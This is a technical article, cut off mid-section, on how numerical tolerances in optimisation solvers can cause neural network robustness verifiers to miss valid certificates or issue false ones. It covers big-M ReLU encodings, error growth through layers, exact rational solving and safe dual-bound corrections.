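# How numerical tolerance settings affect neural network robustness certification

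## What a robustness verifier proves and where tolerances enter

Robustness certification means proving that a neural network classifier gives the same answer for every input close to a given one. Researchers took it up after the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ imperceptibly from an ordinary image or recording but that the network puts in a different class. Testing can find such inputs but cannot show that none remain. A verifier is a program that tries to prove whether any exist, for one trained network and one region of inputs at a time. It works with rounded numbers and often uses general-purpose solvers that accept small errors. Its tolerances are the settings that determine how much error to accept or at what resolution to stop, and they can determine the answer in close cases.

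### The question and the possible answers

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, computes a score for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. For an input x₀ with correct class y and a perturbation radius ε, the perturbation region contains every x whose distance from x₀ is at most ε. Benchmarks often measure distance by the largest change in any single coordinate, which makes the region a box where each coordinate can change independently by up to ε in either direction.

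Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, state the property through the margin. Write f_y(x) for the correct class's score and f_k(x) for the score of a competing class k. The margin is

μ(x) = the smallest value of f_y(x) − f_k(x) over all k ≠ y,

or, put differently, the correct class's score minus the highest competing score. The network is robust at x₀ exactly when the minimum margin, the smallest value of μ anywhere in the region, is above zero. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, ask only for a margin of at least zero, so that a tie counts as safe. On paper the two versions part ways only when the minimum margin is exactly zero. A program that compares numbers up to a tolerance cannot reliably distinguish them at all.

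Verification tools check robustness by determining whether a counterexample exists. In the annual competition for these tools, a specification defines a counterexample as an input inside the region at which the property fails (the latest edition is described in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). If no such input exists, the answer is UNSAT (unsatisfiable) and the network is robust in that region. If one exists, the answer is SAT, and the verifier must provide the input so that others can replay it by running it through the network and checking the scores. A verifier may also return "unknown" or reach its time limit, in which case it has neither a proof nor a counterexample. With ten classes, the definition is a nine-way "or", with one branch for each class that might overtake the correct one, and UNSAT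 requires ruling out all nine.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Some researchers use these terms differently. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it returns "true" whenever the property is true, regardless of what it does when the property is false. They note that a search for adversarial inputs that answers "robust" whenever it finds none meets this definition. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) instead call a verifier complete if it produces a counterexample whenever one exists. The developers of the verifier PyRAT, in their entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, write "correct" for sound and call their tool complete on ReLU networks because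 it always reaches a true-or-false answer given enough time.

"Certificate" varies too. Brau and colleagues use it for a radius within which the prediction cannot change. Here it means evidence from which robustness follows, and that evidence takes several forms. Troxell and colleagues distinguish four:

- a solution to the dual of a simplified problem, which yields a lower bound on the margin
- a division of the region into pieces, with a positive lower bound on each
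- a refutation, showing that no combination of neuron states is compatible with a violation
- an outer approximation of all the outputs the network can reach

A certificate is complete only if it covers the whole region and every competing class. If a verifier splits the region into boxes and leaves even one tiny box undecided, it has not proved robustness.

### How verifiers look for a proof

Most of the methods below target ReLU networks. These networks alternate weighted sums with the function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), so each neuron has two phases. It is active when it passes its input on unchanged and inactive when it outputs zero. Once the phase of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function plus a constant, and minimising the margin is easy. However, the number of phase combinations can double with each added neuron. Exact verification of these networks is NP-complete.

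Bound-propagation methods avoid the combinations by pushing intervals, or linear upper and lower bounds, through the network layer by layer to get a lower bound on the margin. A positive bound proves that the network is robust, but a negative one is inconclusive because the bounds are loose. For example, plain interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of the same quantity as independent, so if x ranges from −1 to 1, it places x − x between −2 and 2.

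When the bound is not positive, branch and bound splits the problem. The verifier either cuts the region in two or picks a neuron whose input can have either sign and treats the positive and negative cases separately. It then recomputes bounds on each part, discards the parts with positive bounds, and keeps splitting the rest.

A mixed-integer encoding instead writes the network as linear constraints, with a variable restricted to 0 or 1 for each neuron whose phase is undecided and "big-M" constants that switch constraints on and off. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi, IBM's CPLEX or HiGHS then solves the resulting problem. The verifier can have the solver minimise the margin, or it can add the constraint that some other class scores at least as high as the correct one and test whether any solution exists. Tolerances affect these two formulations differently. In practice, tools mix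 bound propagation, branch and bound, and mixed-integer encodings. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, runs bound propagation inside branch and bound and uses a mixed-integer formulation on smaller networks.

### The radius is not a tolerance

The perturbation radius ε is part of the property being verified. Raising it enlarges the region, so the minimum margin can only fall or stay the same, and the true answer may change from UNSAT to SAT. A tolerance is a setting of the algorithm, and ideally the answer would not depend on it.

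The separation no longer holds when a program applies a tolerance to the input constraints. If each coordinate may exceed its limit by 10⁻⁶, the program effectively searches a box of radius ε + 10⁻⁶. Ladner and colleagues object to this in earlier editions of the competition, which allowed a fixed tolerance on the constraints when checking counterexamples. Relaxing the constraints can turn an UNSAT problem into a SAT one, so two verifiers with contradictory answers might both count as right.

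A symbol alone doesn't show whether a quantity is a tolerance. For example, δ is a tolerance in δ-complete solvers, but in the test problems of Troxell and colleagues it is a feature of the problem, the gap between the perturbation region and a known point on the decision boundary.

### The tolerances in use

Solvers need tolerances because rounding introduces small errors into every candidate solution, as Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* explains. An exact test would reject solutions that are wrong only in their last digits. Gurobi treats a constraint a·x ≤ b as satisfied if the left side exceeds the right by no more than the feasibility tolerance, and treats a variable as an integer if its value is close enough to an integer. Gurobi's *Parameter Groups* lists more than a dozen such settings, most of which a verifier's user never sees.

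The solver values in the table are documented defaults, which may differ between versions. They come from Gurobi's entries on *FeasibilityTol*, *OptimalityTol* and integer feasibility, IBM's *feasibility tolerance*, and HiGHS's *List of options*.

| Tolerance | What it controls | Typical size |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint feasibility | How far a solution may violate a linear constraint or bound | 10⁻⁶ in Gurobi and in CPLEX; 10⁻⁷ in HiGHS |
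| Integrality | How far a 0-or-1 variable may lie from 0 or 1 | 10⁻⁵ in Gurobi; HiGHS has a mixed-integer feasibility tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
| Dual feasibility | How much apparent room for improvement may remain when the solver declares a linear program optimal | 10⁻⁶ in Gurobi; 10⁻⁷ in HiGHS |
| Optimality gap | How far apart the best solution found and the proven bound may be when a mixed-integer solver stops | 10⁻⁴ relative and 10⁻⁶ absolute in HiGHS |
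| Smallest box | The size below which the search stops splitting the region | No common value; depends on the tool and the scale of the inputs |
| δ | How far a δ-complete solver may relax the constraints before it answers | A setting of the solver; no common value |
| Number format | How many digits survive each arithmetic step | Relative error up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision, 10⁻¹⁶ in double |
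| Counterexample check | How far a replayed counterexample may miss the required violation | Zero on inputs and 10⁻⁴ on outputs in the 2026 competition |

These tolerances cannot be compared directly with a margin, because whether they are small depends on the network's weights and the scale of its scores. A violation of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer becomes 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the scores if the later layers amplify it 200 times. Multiplying the final layer by 1,000 leaves the classifier's answers unchanged but makes its minimum margin 1,000 times larger, while an absolute tolerance does not change.

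Unlike the errors in the other rows, the error from the number format depends on the size of the numbers involved. Szász and colleagues give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double. Adding the same numbers in a different order can also change the result.

### Three errors on one instance

Take a network and a region with a minimum margin of 0.0001. The network is robust and the right answer is UNSAT.

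Suppose the verifier has the solver minimise the margin and stop once the best solution and the proven lower bound are within 0.001 of each other. The solver may find the worst input, with a margin of 0.0001, and stop while the lower bound is still −0.0009. Proving robustness requires a positive lower bound, so the verifier misses a certificate even though the solver has found the true minimum. With HiGHS's default absolute gap of 10⁻⁶, the bound would have to reach at least 0.000099, which is enough for a certificate, but the same default can fail once the minimum margin drops below 10⁻⁶. Branch and bound can also miss a certificate if it reaches the smallest permitted box around the worst input with a bound of, say, −0.0003 and returns "unknown". This output looks the same as an "unknown" returned because the problem was too hard.

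Suppose instead that the verifier checks whether any input makes a competing class score at least as high as the correct one, with a tolerance of 0.001 on that constraint. At the worst input, the competing class falls short by only 0.0001, so the constraint passes and the verifier reports SAT. Replaying that input through the network shows that the correct class still scores higher, so the counterexample is false and the verifier has failed to certify a robust input. A tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on this constraint would have excluded the point. It would not exclude points that rely on small violations of other constraints, if later layers amplify those violations past 0.0001. On 225 instances constructed to be robust, Troxell and colleagues got five SAT answers from the verifier Marabou, two from NeuralSAT and one from nnenum, and they attributed many of the incorrect claims to numerical tolerances.

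A false certificate is possible only when the input is not robust. Suppose the radius in the original instance is slightly larger, so that the minimum margin is −0.0001 and the correct answer is SAT. A developer might accept any lower bound above −0.001 to avoid missing the original certificate, but that rule would also certify the larger radius. Requiring a lower bound of at least +0.001, to guard against rounding, would certify neither. Changing the threshold only replaces one error with the other, so getting both instances right requires bounds that are accurate to roughly the size of the margin.

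A tolerance can also be too tight. IBM warns that if the feasibility tolerance is too low, CPLEX "may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible", and a verifier that treats "infeasible" as proof that no counterexample exists would then issue a false certificate. Tight tolerances also slow the solver. Gurobi mentions much larger iteration counts on numerically difficult models, which can cause a verifier with a time limit to miss more certificates.

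### Completeness on paper and in a program

The usual argument that a method is complete assumes exact arithmetic. A ReLU network with n neurons has at most 2ⁿ phase combinations, and the smallest margin for each one is the optimum of a linear program. Comparing every optimum with zero gives the correct answer, however small the minimum margin is. For methods that split the input region, the argument is that the bounds tighten as the boxes shrink, so if the minimum margin is positive, every box eventually becomes small enough for its bound to be positive too.

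An implemented verifier carries out neither argument exactly. It solves each linear program only up to a tolerance, and the comparison with zero inherits that error. It also stops splitting at a minimum box size or, if none is set, at the resolution of the number format. When the minimum margin is close enough to zero, these computations therefore justify neither UNSAT nor SAT, and more running time does not help.

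Stricter settings narrow the band but do not eliminate it. Gurobi's feasibility and integrality tolerances have a minimum of 10⁻⁹. CPLEX permits an integrality tolerance of zero, but IBM's *integrality tolerance* cautions that rounding may still leave small deviations in some models. For mixed-integer problems in general, Gurobi states that it is "unable to provide a mathematical proof that the solution returned is truly optimal". A verifier that relies on such a solver for its final answer cannot give a stronger guarantee than the solver does, unless it checks the result by other means.

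The network in the proof can also differ from the network in use. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that idealised models and common exchange formats hide details of the final system, such as its number types and numerical optimisations. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact function, from practical soundness, which concerns the rounded outputs of the deployed program, and show that an attacker can build networks to exploit the difference. Even without an attacker, rounding can matter on borderline instances. If a verifier correctly proves a minimum margin of 0.0001, but rounding in the deployed program shifts the difference between two scores by 0.0002 at the worst input, the deployed classifier can still change its answer inside the region.

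## Constraint and integrality tolerances in mixed-integer verifiers

The usual encoding of a ReLU in a mixed-integer verifier can turn an integrality violation of about 10⁻⁵ into an error of about 10⁻².

### The encoding of a ReLU

Let s be the weighted sum that enters a neuron and y = max(s, 0) its output. The verifier first computes bounds l ≤ s ≤ u that hold over the whole perturbation region. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive everywhere and y = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is active everywhere and y = s. Only a neuron with l < 0 < u needs a switch, a variable a that must equal 0 or 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, tie y to s and a with four inequalities:

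- y ≥ s keeps the output from falling below the weighted sum.
- y ≥ 0 keeps it from going negative.
- y ≤ u·a forces y down to 0 when a = 0 and has no effect when a = 1.
- y ≤ s − l(1 − a) forces y down to s when a = 1 and has no effect when a = 0.

With a = 0, the second and third lines give y = 0, and the first then requires s ≤ 0. With a = 1, the first and fourth lines give y = s, and the second requires s ≥ 0. The constraints therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly. The bounds u and −l are the big-M constants, and in exact arithmetic any valid values give the same answer.

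### What the solver accepts

The solver begins by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. If a switch comes out at, say, 0.3, the solver branches by trying a = 0 and a = 1 separately. It stops branching once every switch is within the integrality tolerance of 0 or 1. This tolerance defaults to 10⁻⁵ in both Gurobi and CPLEX, which is ten times looser than either solver's default for ordinary constraints.

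Two further settings determine when the solver stops improving its answer. The optimality tolerance applies to each linear program. The solver stops when moving any one variable would improve the objective by no more than about 10⁻⁶ per unit, a rate of change called the variable's reduced cost. The relative gap applies to the whole search and is measured as a fraction of the best solution's value.

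When the objective is the margin itself, the relative gap is harmless. If the best solution has a margin of 0.005, a relative gap of 10⁻⁴ puts the proven bound at 0.0049995 or higher, which is still positive. However, an absolute gap larger than the margin can leave the proven bound negative.

### A switched-off neuron with a non-zero output

Suppose a neuron has bounds l = −1000 and u = 1000, and s is negative at the worst input in the region, so the true output is 0. With an integrality tolerance of 0.00001, the solver may accept a = 0.00001 as zero. The third constraint then becomes y ≤ 1000 × 0.00001, so the switched-off neuron can output 0.01. If the margin falls one for one with y and its true minimum is 0.005, the solver reports a minimum of 0.005 − 0.01 = −0.005, which wrongly implies that the network is not robust.

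Suppose the verifier had computed u = 10 for the same neuron, with the same network, region and solver settings. The output could then reach at most 10 × 0.00001 = 0.0001, so the computed minimum would be at least 0.0049 and the proof would still hold.

The same error can occur in an active neuron. If a = 0.99999, the fourth constraint allows y to exceed s by 1000 × 0.00001 = 0.01. The first two constraints do not contain a, so the integrality tolerance can raise a neuron's output but not lower it. It can therefore undermine a proof only through neurons whose higher output reduces the margin.

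The tolerance permits this error but does not always cause it. If the linear program returns a = 0.3, the solver branches, and setting a to exactly 0 removes the error. The error remains when a is so close to 0 that the solver does not branch. This can happen if, for example, s = −999.98. The two upper limits on y are then 1000a and 0.02 − 1000a, which meet at a = 0.00001 and y = 0.01. Gurobi describes the same effect in general models as "trickle flow", where a large M multiplied by a nearly zero switch leaves a substantial upper bound on a quantity that should be zero.

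If the verifier reports the solver's answer without checking it, it gives a false counterexample. Running that counterexample through the network would expose the error, but the verifier still could not prove robustness, because the solver's lower bound on the margin is also negative. It would have to answer "unknown" and miss a certificate.

### Which way the error goes

Accepting violations enlarges the set of points that count as solutions, so the minimum over that set is either lower or unchanged. A solver that found this minimum exactly would never overstate the margin, and it would report "no solution" only if the original problem had none. It could therefore miss valid certificates, but it would not issue false ones.

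Actual solvers do not give this guarantee. IBM states that CPLEX does not use its feasibility tolerance to relax bounds or right-hand sides. The tolerance only limits how much the solver's computed values may violate them. CPLEX may therefore accept a slightly infeasible point that it happens to reach, but it does not search the enlarged set for all such points. Its lower bound need not hold for that set, and rounding can push the bound above the true minimum of the original problem.

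Several steps can produce a false certificate. One is a false report of infeasibility, which IBM warns can occur when the feasibility tolerance is too small. *GUROBI MIP Integrality*, in the manual for the modelling program AIMMS, gives the same warning for Gurobi's feasibility and integrality tolerances.

The optimality tolerance can also cause errors. Suppose the solver declares a linear program optimal while one variable can still move by 1,000 units, with a reduced cost that implies an improvement of 10⁻⁶ per unit. The true minimum could be up to 0.001 below the reported one. Large neuron bounds make this error worse too, unless the verifier recomputes a valid bound from the solver's approximate solution.

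The optimality gap can also produce a false certificate if the verifier uses the value of the best solution found instead of the proven lower bound, because that value can be above the true minimum. If the best value found is 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the solver stops at an absolute gap of 10⁻⁶, the true minimum may be negative, in which case the verifier would certify a network that is not robust.

Presolve, the simplification before the search, adds a further risk. If the verifier computes an upper bound u that is slightly too small, the constraint y ≤ u·a excludes outputs that the network can produce, possibly including a counterexample. MIPVerify, which Tjeng and colleagues built, first computes bounds with interval arithmetic and rounds them outward, as Szász and colleagues describe. It then refines these bounds with linear and mixed-integer programs in Gurobi, but the earlier outward rounding does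 not guarantee that the refined bounds are valid.

A verifier can also lack a bound altogether. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) export problems from the verifier Marabou and convert them for SYMPHONY, an open-source solver. The exported files use indicator constraints, which directly set a variable to zero when its switch is on. SYMPHONY does not support these, so the conversion replaces them with big-M constraints, using the variable's upper bound as M, or 100 if the file contains no valid bound. If a variable without a valid bound could reach 150, the converted problem would leave out part of the network's behaviour, and if it could reach only 1, M would be 100 times larger than necessary.

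### How errors grow through later layers

The next layer's weights multiply any error in a neuron's output, so if every neuron in a layer may be off by δ, a weighted sum in the next layer may be off by δ times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The ReLU that follows does not enlarge this error. If each neuron has 100 incoming weights of size 0.1, the error can grow tenfold per layer, and violations of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer could reach 0.01 after four more layers. Random errors would mostly cancel, but minimising the margin favours errors that add up.

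The same weights also widen the neuron bounds, which set the constants in the encoding. In a network with four hidden layers, the same factor of 10 per layer, and inputs that can vary over a range of 0.2, interval arithmetic gives ranges about 2 wide in the first hidden layer and 2,000 wide in the fourth. At an integrality tolerance of 10⁻⁵, a neuron's output could therefore be too high by up to 0.00002 in the first layer and 0.02 in the fourth. Four sets of weights then amplify the first-layer error, while only one amplifies the fourth-layer error, so in the worst case either could shift a final score by up to 0.2.

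### Asking for a counterexample or for the minimum

A verifier can use the solver to search for any counterexample (the feasibility form) or for the smallest margin (the optimisation form). *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) compared the two using Gurobi.

One of Bunel and colleagues' test sets, CollisionDetection, contains 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. The properties came from a binary search for the radius at which the prediction changes, so some lie extremely close to the boundary between SAT and UNSAT. Bunel and colleagues gave each solver two hours per property and counted a false property as solved only if the solver returned a valid counterexample.

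Three of Bunel and colleagues' mixed-integer variants used the feasibility form. The fourth, which minimised the output and stopped at the first solution with a negative value, was the only one to solve all 500 properties. The other three returned spurious counterexamples rather than timing out. They stopped at the first solution with a value of zero, and because of the large big-M constants, some of those solutions were not real violations. Bunel and colleagues give the same explanation for the errors of BlackBox, their baseline that passes the problem directly to Gurobi without exploiting the network's structure.

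An appendix that separates true from false properties shows that all of BlackBox's errors were on false ones. A counterexample existed in each case, but the solver returned the wrong input. The experiment shows that big-M errors occur in practice near the boundary, but none of them kept BlackBox from certifying a robust input. On 188 properties of deeper networks for aircraft collision avoidance, Bunel and colleagues observed no incorrect answers, although most methods timed out on the hardest cases. Troxell and colleagues did obtain false SAT answers on robust inputs, some of them at 0.999 times the exact robustness radius.

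Minimising helps when the property is false, because the solver can continue past zero to a point where the violation exceeds the numerical error. It helps less when the property is true with a small margin. In the worked example, the computed minimum is −0.005, so the solver would stop there in either form.

The optimisation form still has two advantages on true properties. First, it returns a minimum, which the verifier can compare with the largest error that the tolerances allow. A minimum of −0.005 is inconclusive if the encoding can be off by 0.01, whereas "solution found" alone does not show how close the case was. Second, it always has a solution, since the original input satisfies every constraint. If the solver reports infeasibility, the verifier can recognise a numerical failure instead of mistaking it for a proof.

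### Numerical trouble in published experiments

Verification papers do not always report their solver tolerances. Tjeng and colleagues, for instance, include the processor model and solver version (Gurobi 7.5.2) in their description of the computing environment, but no tolerances. A reader who wants to know how far a binary variable could deviate from 0 or 1 has to assume the defaults.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) are more explicit in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. They used linear programs without 0-or-1 variables, so integrality tolerances did not apply, but very small weights in their convolutional networks made the programs numerically unstable. The solutions were imprecise, and some of the programs built from those solutions were infeasible. They therefore treated every weight or computed bound below 10⁻⁵ as zero, noting that Gurobi's default feasibility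 and optimality tolerances are 10⁻⁶. They acknowledge that they "end up solving an approximate problem rather than the exact problem".

The error from that approximation depends on the layer. In the smaller of their convolutional networks for handwritten digits, a neuron in the second layer has 256 incoming weights. If all of them were just below 10⁻⁵ and every incoming value were 1, deleting them would change the weighted sum by almost 0.0026. The actual change is probably much smaller, since few neurons would lose all their weights. But it can go in either direction, so an image that the linear programs certify with a very small margin might not be robust on the original network.

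Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, give a rough indication of the error in practice. They used MIPVerify to find inputs whose minimum margin was barely positive. When they started searching from the minimum MIPVerify had computed, they allowed an empirically chosen 3 × 10⁻⁶ on either side for the verifier's numerical error. This is a working value for small image classifiers, not a bound, but it is thousands of times smaller than the error in the worked example, which suggests that a solver with good neuron bounds usually stays far from the worst case. They also note that other researchers had seen MIPVerify and the verifier Reluplex occasionally give incorrect results on large benchmarks.

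### Tighter neuron bounds

The most direct remedy is to reduce u and −l, since the integrality error is proportional to them. MIPVerify first computes fast interval bounds, then solves linear programs only for neurons whose phase is still undecided. If a better bound shows that a neuron's phase is fixed, the neuron no longer needs a binary variable and so has no integrality error. In one handwritten-digit network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of 121 per image remained undecided.

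Keeping separate constants for the two sides also matters. Some earlier encodings used one constant, M = max(−l, u), for both. For a neuron with l = −1000 and u = 10, this puts 1000 back into the constraint y ≤ u·a and restores the error of 0.01. When Tjeng and colleagues switched to a single constant on the same digit network, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 to about 4,600 seconds, and 3% of the images timed out. They measured speed, not numerical error, but tighter constants improve both, and the only drawback is the time needed to compute the bounds.

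Removing small weights before deployment can also help. Tjeng and colleagues set 80% of the first-layer weights and 25% of the second-layer weights of another digit classifier to zero and rescaled the rest. Test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the share of images that timed out fell from 16% to 3%. They expected part of the benefit to come from a narrower range of coefficients, which eases numerical problems, and part from a smaller model, but their experiment did not separate the two effects. The certificates apply to the deployed network as long as it is the sparse version, whereas deleting weights only inside the verifier certifies a different network from the one in use.

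### Smaller tolerances

In the worked example, an integrality tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would limit the false output to 0.001 and leave a positive minimum of 0.004. At Gurobi's smallest setting, 10⁻⁹, the limit would be 0.000001. Tightening the integrality tolerance increases solving time, as it does with the feasibility tolerance. But according to Gurobi's *IntFeasTol*, loosening it rarely makes the solver faster, so a verifier has little reason to go above the default.

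Gurobi also cautions that a smaller integrality tolerance often does little to prevent trickle flows, and recommends the IntegralityFocus setting instead. According to IBM, if a CPLEX user requests a tolerance of zero and rounding leaves a deviation above 10⁻¹⁰, the solver returns a status other than the usual "optimal". A verifier that requests zero has to handle that status explicitly and should not treat it as a proof.

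Extra running time matters most on borderline instances, which are slow even at default settings. Jia and Rinard found that the solver often became extremely slow as they approached the boundary of robustness. A tighter tolerance may therefore change the cause of an "unknown" result from a false counterexample to the time limit. To limit the extra time, a verifier can run the default settings first and repeat the solve with tighter ones only if replay rejects the counterexample.

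The verifier can also split the suspicious neuron, solving one problem with s ≤ 0 and y = 0 and another with s ≥ 0 and y = s. Neither problem contains the switch or its big-M constants, so only the feasibility tolerance applies to that neuron. Verifiers based on branch and bound do this routinely and may rarely need a mixed-integer solver. *FocusBranch* (2026), which presents a verifier for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, reports that the verifier called Gurobi's mixed-integer solver at least once on 206 of 2,799 verified instances (7.4%), so the integrality tolerance cannot have affected the other certificates.

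### Exact rational solving

A solver can avoid tolerances entirely by computing with fractions. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) introduces such a mode for mixed-integer linear problems in SCIP, an open-source solver. It reads every coefficient as an exact rational number and simplifies the problem in rational arithmetic. In the worked example, this mode could accept only a = 0 or a = 1, so the switched-off neuron would output exactly 0 and the minimum would be 0.005.

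Doing every step with fractions would be too slow, so SCIP uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic where it can make the result safe. It solves most linear programs approximately, then corrects their lower bounds with directed rounding, which rounds in the direction that keeps the bounds valid. It calls an exact linear solver if the correction fails and at selected points in the search, for example when all the integer variables have fixed values. When a heuristic finds an approximate solution, SCIP fixes the integer variables at rounded values and solves the remaining problem exactly. It can also log the steps of its proof so that a separate program can check them.

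Hojny and colleagues compared SCIP's exact mode with its default mode on a standard collection of mixed-integer problems, using three random seeds per problem and a two-hour limit. The exact mode solved 161 instances and the default mode 342. On instances that at least one version solved, the exact mode took about 11 times as long. Much of the difference comes from features that the exact mode does not yet support. Compared with a floating-point version without those features, it was 2.6 times slower on the same set.

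The benchmark consisted of general optimisation problems, so the slowdown on robustness queries could be larger or smaller. Some of the extra work in the benchmark came from having to close the optimality gap completely. A robustness query depends only on the sign of the minimum, so a verifier could in principle stop as soon as the lower bound became positive. In 2020, Jia and Rinard wrote that exact and conservative mixed-integer solvers had limited performance and that nobody had applied them to neural network verification. The simplest use of SCIP's exact mode would be to run it on the few borderline instances that an ordinary solver leaves undecided.

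An exact solver also cannot correct errors in the encoding, because it uses the weights and the bounds l and u as they appear in the input file. If the export rounds the weights to six digits, the proof applies to the rounded network. If u is too small, the encoding may exclude a real counterexample, and the solver may then wrongly report that none exists, even with exact arithmetic.

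## Turning an approximate solution into a checkable certificate

Keeping the ordinary floating-point solver and controlling only the last step takes less computation than using an exact solver, which avoids tolerances by controlling every step of the search. In that last step, the verifier uses the numbers the solver returns to compute a lower bound on the margin that holds even if those numbers are slightly wrong. The method relies on duality, a standard property of linear programs.

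### A lower bound from any dual vector

Once a verifier has fixed the phase of every neuron, or replaced the undecided ReLUs with linear constraints, it has a linear program. Let x be the list of all unknowns (pixels and neuron values), and let c·x be the margin. The program is

minimise c·x, subject to Ax = b and l ≤ x ≤ u.

The equations Ax = b describe the network's weighted sums, and l and u are the bounds on each unknown. Now take any vector y with one entry per equation. Every feasible x satisfies y·(Ax) = y·b, so

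c·x = b·y + (c − Aᵀy)·x.

The first term on the right is a fixed number. The second is a sum with one term per unknown, and over the box each term is smallest at one end of that unknown's range. Adding these smallest values to b·y gives a lower bound on the margin. The vector y is called a dual vector, and the dual problem is to find the y that gives the highest bound. The bound is still valid if y is poorly chosen, but it is weaker.

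A solver returns y together with a vector d of reduced costs, which should equal c − Aᵀy. Its own lower bound is

V = b·y + the sum over j of min(dⱼlⱼ, dⱼuⱼ).

Because of rounding and tolerances, d is usually a little off. The error r = c − Aᵀy − d is the residual. Since c·x = b·y + d·x + r·x, the bound that actually holds is

minimum of c·x ≥ V + the sum over j of min(rⱼlⱼ, rⱼuⱼ).

The last sum is the worst case of the residual over the box. Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina published this kind of safe bound in 2004. Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues call their paper seminal in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds*. In *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming*, Steffy and Wolter derive the same correction for maximisation problems. If the program also contains "at least" inequalities, their entries in y must not be negative. When the solver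 returns −10⁻⁹ for one of these entries, the verifier sets it to zero and recomputes the residual.

A program with two unknowns shows why the correction matters. Let the margin be x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.0005, with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and both unknowns between 0 and 1. The minimum is −0.0005, at x₁ = 1, so the network is not robust. Suppose the solver returns d = (0, 1) and y = 1.001 instead of the exact y = 1. Its reported bound is 1.001 − 1.0005 = 0.0005, which would falsely certify the network as robust. The residual is −0.001 for each unknown, so the correction subtracts 0.002 from the bound. The result, −0.0015, is a valid lower bound, but it is negative and so does not certify robustness.

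The verifier can also discard the solver's d and recompute it from y. Here that gives d = (−0.001, 0.999) and a bound of exactly −0.0005. The recomputed bound is never lower than the corrected one, and in the worst case the two are equal.

### What the correction costs

Suppose the solver reports a lower bound of 0.0005 on the margin for a 28 × 28 pixel image, where each pixel can vary between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the residual for each pixel is 0.000001 in size, which matches Gurobi's default dual feasibility tolerance. If every residual has the sign that lowers the bound, the correction is 784 × 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000784. The corrected bound is −0.000284, which doesn't certify robustness even though the network may well be robust.

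The correction prevents false certificates, but it can also prevent a valid one when the margin is smaller than the correction. A more accurate solution can often recover the lost certificate, whereas it cannot make up for a loose relaxation. If the linear program's true minimum is 0.0005, some y proves that bound, but the solver has not found it. Reducing the residuals to 10⁻⁹ would shrink the correction to less than 0.000001, but solving would take longer.

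Narrower ranges also help. If the verifier formulates a robustness problem with ε = 0.1 in terms of the change to each pixel, every range runs from −0.1 to 0.1 instead of from 0 to 1. The same residuals then lower the bound by at most 0.0000784, and it stays above 0.0004. Wide ranges on hidden neurons increase the possible reduction, so the neuron bounds that control the integrality error in a mixed-integer encoding also control how much must be subtracted to make the dual bound safe.

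The correction holds only if those bounds are valid. Rounding in its arithmetic could also raise the result. To guard against this, Guilbeau and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic over hand-written rounding instructions. Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper limit through each operation.

Guilbeau and colleagues give this advice from experience, having found sign errors in two of the 2004 paper's formulas. Later papers had cited it extensively without reporting the errors, and Guilbeau and colleagues noticed them only when their own optimisation program produced contradictory results. They tested the printed formulas on a portfolio problem with four unknowns and a minimum of about 14,667. The erroneous version gave a lower bound of −30,333, which is valid but too low to be useful. When they reversed the sign of the objective, the minimum became −18,000 and the formula gave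 an invalid lower bound of −3,023, well above the minimum. In a verifier, an invalid bound like this could certify a network that is not robust. The corrected formulas gave 14,526 and −18,963, roughly 1% and 5% below the true values. Solvers also differ in the sign they give to dual values, so a developer can make the same mistake with a correct formula.

The box formula fails if an unknown has no finite bound. Missing bounds are common in general optimisation, and 31 of the 59 test problems in Steffy and Wolter lacked at least one. Their alternative, project-and-shift, repairs the dual vector by solving a system of linear equations for a change that cancels the residual. If that change makes some entries negative, the method moves the result towards a stored dual solution with positive entries until none is negative. The computationally intensive preparation happens once, at the root of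 the search tree, and the conditions for it held in 57 of the 59 problems. Keil's *Verified Linear Programming* presents a theorem by Christian Jansson that also covers infinite bounds and coincides with Neumaier and Shcherbina's result when all bounds are finite.

Network verifiers normally have finite bounds for every neuron, so they rarely need these methods to get a bound at all. Project-and-shift could still be useful when the neuron bounds are finite but very large, because its result may not depend on them.

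### Semidefinite relaxations

Some verifiers use semidefinite programs, which can give tighter bounds than linear ones because they represent products of unknowns. A ReLU with input s and output z satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0, and the last condition contains products. The relaxation collects all products of pairs of unknowns in a matrix X and treats its entries as new unknowns. It requires X to be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalue. Every matrix computed from actual pixel and neuron values meets this condition.

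Write ⟨C, X⟩ for the sum of the entrywise products of two matrices. The program minimises ⟨C, X⟩ subject to equations ⟨Aᵢ, X⟩ = bᵢ. As before, any vector y allows a rearrangement:

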